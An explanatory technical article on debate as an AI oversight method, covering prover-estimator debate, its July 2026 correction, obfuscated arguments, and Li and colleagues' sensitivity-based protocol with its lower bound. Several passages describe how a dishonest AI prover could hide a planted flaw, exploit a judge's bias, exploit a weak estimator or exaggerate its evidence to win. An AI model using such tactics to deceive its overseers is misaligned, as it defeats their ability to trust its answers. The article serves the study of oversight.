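Now suppose the prover's claim is false. The prover splits it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one of them is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can report that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 10 percent chance of being the false one.

The prover has to choose a subclaim and will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate of 90 percent is off by 0.1. If the prover hides the possible flaw among ten further subclaims, the estimator gives each a 1 percent chance of being false and is usually off by only 0.01.

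On average, the prover does not gain even the 0.01. If it says "too low" and the judge then decides the subclaim, it gains 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover could gain on average only if it knew something about where the flaw is.

The example also shows why the estimator gives probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, all ten would be true in about 35 percent of draws. That would contradict its statement that the main claim is false, and a prover that had said "too low" would gain 0.35 on average before weighting. The estimator avoids this by putting all its probability on combinations with exactly one false subclaim.

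### What the two theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a completeness theorem and a soundness theorem. Both use the following symbols:

- *x* is a question, *L*(*x*) its correct answer and *A*(*x*) the prover's answer.
- *d* is the number of splits before the judge decides.
- *ρ* is the stability factor that the rules allow at each split.
- *V* is the prover's total reward.
- *γ* is a share of the questions, less than one half.
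- *η* is a small allowance for the estimator's imperfections.

For completeness, the prover must be able to answer both the question and every subclaim that could come up, and its argument must be *ρ*-stable at every step that the debate could reach. Each of these conditions may fail on at most a share *γ* of questions. The prover then has a strategy for which, on at least a share 1 − 2*γ* of questions and against any estimator,

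E[*V*] ≥ 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1).

Here, E[*V*] is the average reward over the random draws. For soundness, the prover may use any strategy and any argument, however unstable or obfuscated. There is always an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward over all questions to

E[*V*] ≤ P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)]/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*.

For example, if *ρ* is 2 and there are four splits, an honest prover that meets the conditions earns at least 1/32 (about 0.031) per debate. A prover that answers only 60 percent of questions correctly earns at most about 0.019 plus *η*. Since soundness does not depend on stability, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability for usefulness but not for safety.

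They also show that training that reaches the right equilibrium produces correct answers on more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions if the prover fails each of the two conditions on at most a share *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions. Here *ε* is the error rate that a developer is aiming for. With *ε* at 1 percent and the numbers above, more than 95 percent of answers are correct if the prover fails each condition on at most one question in 3,200, which is a demanding requirement for arguments in ordinary language.

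A developer can use the prover's average reward as a check. If it stays well below 0.031, either the prover's answers are often wrong or its arguments are too fragile. A reward near 0.031 is good evidence of correct answers only if the estimator is strong, since a prover could also earn that much by exploiting a weak one.

### How the estimator keeps up

The estimator needs probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, but it does not need to know which subclaims are true. Similarly, if it rains one day in ten and a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain every day, nobody can profit by betting against the forecasts without some way to tell which days will be rainy. If a gambler notices that the air pressure falls before it rains, the forecaster has to take pressure into account too.

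The soundness proof constructs the estimator in much the same way. It begins with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. If the prover could perform a test that, on average over the questions, tells answers drawn from these probabilities apart from the true ones, the construction shifts the probabilities to reduce the difference. It repeats this until no such test remains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of corrections is limited. The finished estimator repeatedly calls the prover's own strategy, so they measure its computation in multiples of the prover's.

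Nobody can carry out this construction, because every correction requires the true answers. It proves that a good estimator of limited size exists, but ordinary training would still have to find one. It might not, since models in Guan and Hou's experiments settled into uninformative strategies.

The estimator's size is at most proportional to

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/*η*²,

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split and *n* is the length of the question in bits. The exponential term arises because the estimator has to represent a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers.

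| Subclaims per split (*q*) | Combinations of answers | *q* · 2^(3*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 128 |
| **3** | 8 | 1,536 |
| **5** | 32 | 163,840 |
| **10** | 1,024 | About 10.7 billion |

With one hidden falsehood among ten subclaims, the estimator could take a shortcut because all ten looked alike. The general proof does not rely on such shortcuts, so the bound is reasonable only for small values of *q*. The allowance *η* must also be small. Guaranteeing 95 percent correct answers in the example above requires an *η* of about 0.0003, which multiplies the computation by another ten million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the two debaters' computing effort as comparable, but this refers to how the effort grows with the length of the question. In practice, the estimator in the proof could need vastly more computation than the prover.

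### What happens to honest but fragile arguments

Suppose an honest prover has a true claim but can support it only with an argument in which every step matters. Each claim depends on ten subclaims, there are four levels of splitting, and the rules set *ρ* at 4. The estimator can treat this argument exactly like an obfuscated one. It says the claim is false, so one of the ten subclaims must be false, and so on through each level.

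These estimates are all consistent, so the prover earns nothing until the judge decides. By then the error has shrunk to 1/10⁴, and the prover earns 0.0001. If the estimator had admitted the claim was true, the prover would have earned 1/4⁵, or about 0.001. The estimator therefore does better by denying the true claim, even if the prover knows every step is correct.

A developer could admit the honest argument by raising *ρ* to 10, but would then need on the order of 10,000 debates to get a useful training signal, as many as if the critic chose branches at random. With a *ρ* of 4, the developer would need on the order of 4⁴, or 256.

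Mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on less exact evidence. They present this neat division of the important problems as an optimistic hope.

Another approach is to gather more evidence. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary posted with their preprint, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report that a fragile argument has a stable version if enough independent evidence supports each claim at the bottom. The stable version takes a majority vote at every level, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

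The protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* describes sources that share a hidden assumption and so fail together. If nine independent sources are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time. If all nine rely on the same faulty assumption, the majority can be wrong 10 percent of the time, although each source alone looks as reliable as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety also depends on independence if debaters use voting to make arguments stable.

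### The correction of July 2026

The June 2025 preprint contained an error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026. The rules and bounds given here come from the corrected version and place different requirements on both players than the original did.

In the 2025 summary, the estimator gives each subclaim a probability that may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true. Under the corrected rules, it gives a single distribution over all combinations of answers, and the prover chooses a subclaim based on the overall probability of each one.

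Brown-Cohen and Irving explained that the original stability condition required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. For example, an estimator that gave every subclaim a 90 percent chance should have given the main claim something like 95 percent. The corrected definition is looser and allows errors to grow by a factor of *ρ* at each split. More arguments satisfy it, but the guaranteed reward for honesty falls as *ρ* rises.

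### Whether the protocol solves the original problem

The mathematics impressed Barnes, but she thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of the problem. In the discussion below the 2025 summary, she wrote that she did not think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano, including the debates about physics. She also called the paper's title somewhat misleading.

Her objection concerns completeness. A debate protocol can always stop obfuscated arguments from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is letting honest arguments win when they are just as long and fragile as obfuscated ones, and prover-estimator debate does not guarantee that they will.

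Jacob Pfau, a researcher who works with Irving, asked why Barnes was not more encouraged, since obfuscated arguments are a problem only for completeness under the new protocol. She answered that she had always seen them as only a completeness problem.

Irving agreed with her assessment and did not claim that the protocol handles the original examples. He said experiments since 2020 had mostly been too weak to detect the problem. He said his team hoped to run more debates between people and build sets of questions designed to reveal it. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

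Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, honest debaters may usually be able to find an argument that is both short and stable. She thought the debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol could accept a long mathematical proof that experts can check quickly, while still rejecting an argument about the factors of a huge number.

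Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist by having two debaters read a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. The judge would not have seen the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to rely on a sense of which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

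### What the debaters and the judge must know

The guarantee also fails if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Suppose the claim is split only once, into ten subclaims, and *ρ* is 4. A prover that has planted an error in the third subclaim can choose that subclaim, say that the estimator's 90 percent is too high, and receive 0.9 when the judge finds the error. An honest prover is guaranteed only 1/16.

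When a commenter asked about this, Irving replied that the two debaters are supposed to have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thought the prover should be unable to hide things if the estimator can also see the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expected it to find arguments the estimator cannot defend against.

The prover could also exploit a judge's bias by wording its subclaims to suit it. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined judges who always rate claims with a negative tone as improbable. The estimator could try to predict the judge's verdicts instead of the truth, but biased verdicts may contradict one another, and the prover could win by pointing that out. Irving called systematic bias a big issue and noted that it could give wrong results even if people checked every branch.

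### Why the guarantee is an average and the prover moves first

Soundness limits what a dishonest prover earns on average over many questions, but the prover may still profit on some of them. In the example with ten subclaims, each question's flaw is in a fixed place. A prover that always picks the third subclaim and says "too high" gains 0.9 whenever the flaw is there. It loses 0.1 on each of the other questions, so it gains nothing overall if the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere.

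The average may be enough for training, because it determines which strategies are rewarded. It is less reassuring for someone who needs to trust the verdict on one important question, because the judge could reward a false answer to that question even if the protocol worked as intended.

The prover also has to commit to its strategy before the estimator does, because the soundness proof builds an estimator to match one particular prover, by playing the prover's strategy against itself. The resulting solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other makes its best response. Going first doesn't hurt an honest prover, because its strategy works against every estimator. But a dishonest prover that changes its strategy may beat an estimator built for the old one, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each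 update to the prover.

Li and colleagues consider this guarantee much weaker than one in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the other player does, so they expect training to be less stable. Their own protocol, from October 2026, still requires stable arguments, but its guarantee holds for every individual question, whichever player commits first.

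## Letting the critic win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors

In prover-estimator debate, the critic needs probabilities that the prover cannot beat, and the proof gives no practical way to find them. The critic's task is easier in the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026. It only has to work out how strongly the prover's conclusion depends on each subclaim, without knowing which subclaim is false. If a few errors could overturn the conclusion too easily, the critic shows this and the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the critic draws a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one.

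Li and colleagues use the example of an AI system that has written a research paper in the social sciences. Suppose the prover defends its claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Both sides accept the rule that the claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. A round has three steps:

1. The prover states one subclaim for each paper and says which subclaims are true. If its answers don't imply its main claim under the agreed rule, it loses.
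2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the result is above a limit *ρ*, which the rules set in advance, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic draws a subclaim, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. In the next round, the prover has to defend its answer to that subclaim.

After *d* rounds, a person judges the subclaim that remains, and the prover wins if the person agrees with its answer.

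Suppose the prover says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 of the 99 do, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of its 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random, without reading any papers, has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26 percent) of finding a false subclaim. But if the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and a random pick might have only a 2 percent chance of finding it.

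### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. It comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces the definition to Tal (2013) and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016).

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. In the hospital example from the previous section, the power stays on if at least two of three generators start. If the prover says that all three start, the subclaims about any two generators form a sensitive block, and so do all three subclaims. A single subclaim does not, because the other two generators would keep the power on.

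To calculate the sensitivity, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. For each subclaim, the blocks that contain it may have a combined weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this condition:

maximize Σ *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks *B*, subject to Σ *w*(*B*) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain *i*, for every subclaim *i*.

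This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. For the hospital, the best solution gives each pair a weight of 1/2. Each generator belongs to two pairs, whose weights add up to its limit of 1, and the total over all three pairs is 1.5. If the weights had to be whole numbers, only one pair could have a nonzero weight, and the total would be 1.

The result matches the stability factor of 1.5 in the previous section. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the two values always match. An argument is *ρ*-stable at a given step exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at that step, calculated from the correct answers, is at most *ρ*.

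Every linear program has a dual, and the dual of this one puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks. It gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more and minimizes the total weight, while requiring the weights in every sensitive block to add up to at least 1. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the original program as packing weight onto blocks and the dual as distributing weight so that it hits every block. The best totals of the two programs are always equal. For the hospital, the dual gives each generator a weight of 1/2, which again totals 1.5.

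The critic divides each of these weights by their total to get probabilities, so it draws each generator with probability one third. If the prover's claim is false, at least two generators fail to start, and the critic has at least a two-thirds chance of drawing one of them. Two thirds is 1 divided by the sensitivity, 1.5.

The best probabilities are often unequal. Suppose the hospital also needs a full fuel tank. The dual gives the tank a weight of 1 and each generator 1/2, for a total of 2.5, so the critic draws the tank 40 percent of the time and each generator 20 percent. If the hospital would lose power, either the tank is not full or at least two generators fail, so the critic has at least a 40 percent chance of drawing a false subclaim. If it drew all four with equal probability and only the tank subclaim were false, its chance would be 25 percent.

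The calculation can be large. With ten subclaims there are at most 1,023 blocks, which a computer can easily list. The majority vote over 99 papers can have more than 10²⁹ sensitive blocks, and the critic can do the calculation only because all the supporting papers have the same role in the vote. The method therefore needs rules that either have few subclaims or are regular enough that the critic doesn't have to list every block.

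### Majority votes and conjunctions

If the prover counts *k* of the 99 papers as support, at least *k* − 49 of those answers must be wrong for the claim to be false. The sensitivity is *k*/(*k* − 49).

| Papers the prover counts as support | Errors needed to overturn the claim | Sensitivity | Critic's chance of drawing a false subclaim if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
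| **55** | 6 | 9.2 | At least 11% |
| **60** | 11 | 5.5 | At least 18% |
| **66** | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| **80** | 31 | 2.6 | At least 39% |
| **99** | 50 | 2.0 | At least 51% |

With a limit of 4, the prover needs at least 66 supporting papers. If the true number is between 50 and 65, the claim is true under the agreed rule, but an honest prover loses as soon as it reports the number. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because an argument that depends on imprecise human judgments should not fail when one of those judgments changes.

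A mistake that most of the papers share can mislead this protocol too, if no judge would notice it.

A conjunction is true only if all of its subclaims are, so if the prover says that all *q* subclaims are true, each one is a sensitive block by itself. Every block can have a weight of 1, which makes the sensitivity *q*. If there are ten subclaims and only one is false, a critic that checks one subclaim at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. But if the limit on sensitivity is 4, the prover loses immediately, because the sensitivity is 10.

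The sensitivity depends on the prover's answers as well as on the rule. Suppose a software release is safe only if it passes ten tests, and the prover says it is unsafe because it fails the seventh. Every sensitive block must include the seventh test, since the release cannot be safe while that test fails. The sensitivity is therefore 1, and the critic always draws the seventh test. Under this protocol, it is much easier to argue that one of many requirements fails than that all of them hold.

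### The chance of catching a false answer

Suppose the prover answers the current claim incorrectly but passes the checks in steps 1 and 2. Let *B* be the set of subclaims it answered incorrectly. *B* cannot be empty, because correct answers to all the subclaims would imply the correct answer to the claim. Reversing the answers in *B* makes every answer correct and so reverses the conclusion, so *B* is a sensitive block.

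In the dual solution, every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is at most *ρ*. The critic therefore draws a subclaim from *B* with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*, although it does not know what *B* contains. The prover then has to defend another false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the probability that the prover has either failed a check or is left with a false answer for the person to reject is at least

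1/*ρ*^*d*.

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, the critic has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in each run. The critic may therefore lose more than 98 percent of runs in which the prover is wrong. The verdict becomes reliable only when the judge repeats the debate and rejects the answer if the prover loses any run. About 190 runs are enough to catch a false answer with a probability of 95 percent.

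If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, or bottom-level claims. A person judges at most 190 of them over the 190 runs. With six rounds, the protocol would need about 12,300 runs, while the tree would have about 940 billion leaves. The protocol needs far fewer judgments than checking every leaf would, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

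There is no saving for pure conjunctions. The limit has to be at least *q* for the prover's argument to pass, so *ρ*^*d* is at least *q*^*d*, the number of leaves in the full tree. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano built from logical statements are pure conjunctions. After ten splits, finding the one false leaf among 1,024 with a probability of 95 percent takes almost 3,100 runs, about three times as much work as reading every leaf once, because random draws often repeat leaves.

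Honest arguments can have this form too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a natural way to check a long computation is to split its record into halves, then split each half again, down to single steps. The record is correct only if both halves are correct, so the argument is a conjunction at every level.

A sensitivity limit of 4 does not by itself exclude such arguments, because a prover could break a conjunction of 64 claims into six levels of two-way splits. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, so the argument would pass every check. The number of rounds therefore matters as much as the limit on sensitivity. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, the prover can use a conjunction of at most 64 claims, however it arranges them.

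### When honesty is the best strategy

By the completeness theorem, an honest prover wins with certainty, whatever the critic does, if a tree of subclaims supports its answer and the sensitivity is within the limit at every step. The prover must also be able to find each split and answer every subclaim correctly, but it does not have to write out the whole tree. With three rounds and 99 subclaims per round, it gives 297 answers in each run.

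In theory, such a prover never loses a run, so repeating the debate does it no harm. But the proof assumes that the person who answers at the end of each run is always correct. If people made random mistakes in 1 percent of these judgments, an honest prover would have about an 85 percent chance of losing at least one of 190 runs. The judge would then have to decide based on how often the prover loses. An honest prover would lose about 1 percent of its runs, and one with a false answer might lose as few as 2.5 percent, so telling them apart would take many more than 190 runs.

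Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate does not guarantee this. Li and colleagues prove their results mathematically and do not train any models.

The claim about the prover holds only if the true answer has a stable argument. Suppose the game has one round, after which a person judges the paper that the critic draws. If exactly 50 papers support the claim, an honest prover loses every run. A prover that says 66 papers support it gives 16 false answers, but it passes the sensitivity check and survives 76 percent of runs (50/66). If only 49 papers supported the claim, making it false, a prover that said 66 would still survive 74 percent of runs.

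Rewarding each run separately in training would therefore teach the prover to exaggerate its evidence whenever the honest total was too close. Rejecting an answer after any loss would remove most of this incentive, since an exaggerating prover would almost certainly lose at least one of many runs. But this rule would reject narrowly true claims as well as narrowly false ones.

The critic has much less opportunity to misbehave. It cannot win by expressing vague doubt, because its objection is a calculation the judge can repeat, and it gains nothing by inventing an error, because the subclaim is chosen at random. It also never has to concede a conclusion it believes is false.

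A computer program could do the critic's whole job. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses this idea in a more general proof. If the honest critic's strategy is efficient, the judge can run it directly, which turns the debate into a check on a single prover. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the judge would only need a program that solves the linear program and draws a random number. The second AI system is then unnecessary unless it has information about where the errors are that the random draw does not use.

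### Why other protocols cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the work any protocol requires. They combine the judge and an honest critic into a single checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims. The checker may exchange messages with the prover and look up the human judgment on any leaf, choosing each leaf based on the earlier answers.

Suppose every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and let *m* be the number of judgments that the checker may look up. Li and colleagues show that some other set of human judgments would reverse the main conclusion while changing the checker's probability of accepting it by at most

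*m*/*ρ*^*d*.

The proof uses the block weights from the first linear program. In a tree with *d* levels, the main conclusion's sensitivity to the leaves is at least *ρ*^*d*. An averaging argument shows that, however the checker divides its *m* lookups among the leaves, it visits some sensitive block with probability at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*. Reversing the judgments in that block reverses the conclusion, but the checker cannot detect the change unless it looks at one of those judgments.

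A checker that is right at least 95 percent of the time in both cases therefore needs at least 0.9 × *ρ*^*d* lookups. When *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 3, that is 58 lookups, compared with about 190 for the protocol. Both numbers are proportional to *ρ*^*d*, so Li and colleagues call their protocol optimal for each individual problem, apart from constant factors.

The bound covers the critic's lookups as well as the judge's. The 2023 protocol that makes the prover write out every step saves human time without reducing the total work, because a person judges only one disputed step but the critic has to check all of them. For the tree with 99 subclaims per claim, the critic would have to check 970,299 leaves.

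The proof also assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If they all contained the same one, a single lookup would answer them all. The most important assumption is that the checker has only black-box access to human judgment, meaning it can learn about that judgment only by asking one question at a time. It cannot deduce one judgment from another or examine the process that produces them.

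Some tasks have a structure that avoids this problem. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how a judge can check one prover without a critic. In one of their methods, the judge needs to look up only one answer if the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a relatively simple algebraic formula that relates the answers to one another. One can convert an ordinary database into this form, but no such formula is known for human judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods would work for people, since the judge would in effect have to read the code that produces a person's judgments.

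Chen and colleagues also give methods for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers is wrong. Robustness is closely related to low sensitivity, but it treats all the answers alike. If the prover says that 66 of the 99 papers support its claim, the conclusion can survive 16 errors. If 17 of those 66 answers are false, a critic that picks one paper at random from all 99 finds a false answer 17 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a critic that picks only from the 66 said to support the claim.

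Chiesa and colleagues suggest attaching a digital signature to each answer. The prover asks all the necessary questions and collects signed answers, which a judge can verify without asking again. This works even for fragile conjunctions. But someone has to answer every question and sign each answer, so the method would save human judges no time. It is more useful when the answers come from a database or a laboratory instrument.

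Li and colleagues leave open whether another protocol could overcome the limit set by sensitivity. In their protocol, the critic only analyzes the structure of the argument and does not use its ability to solve the same problems as the prover. They suggest that another protocol could use this ability, perhaps by exploiting the prover's computational limits. They also suggest looking for another way to relax the black-box assumption, but do not propose one.
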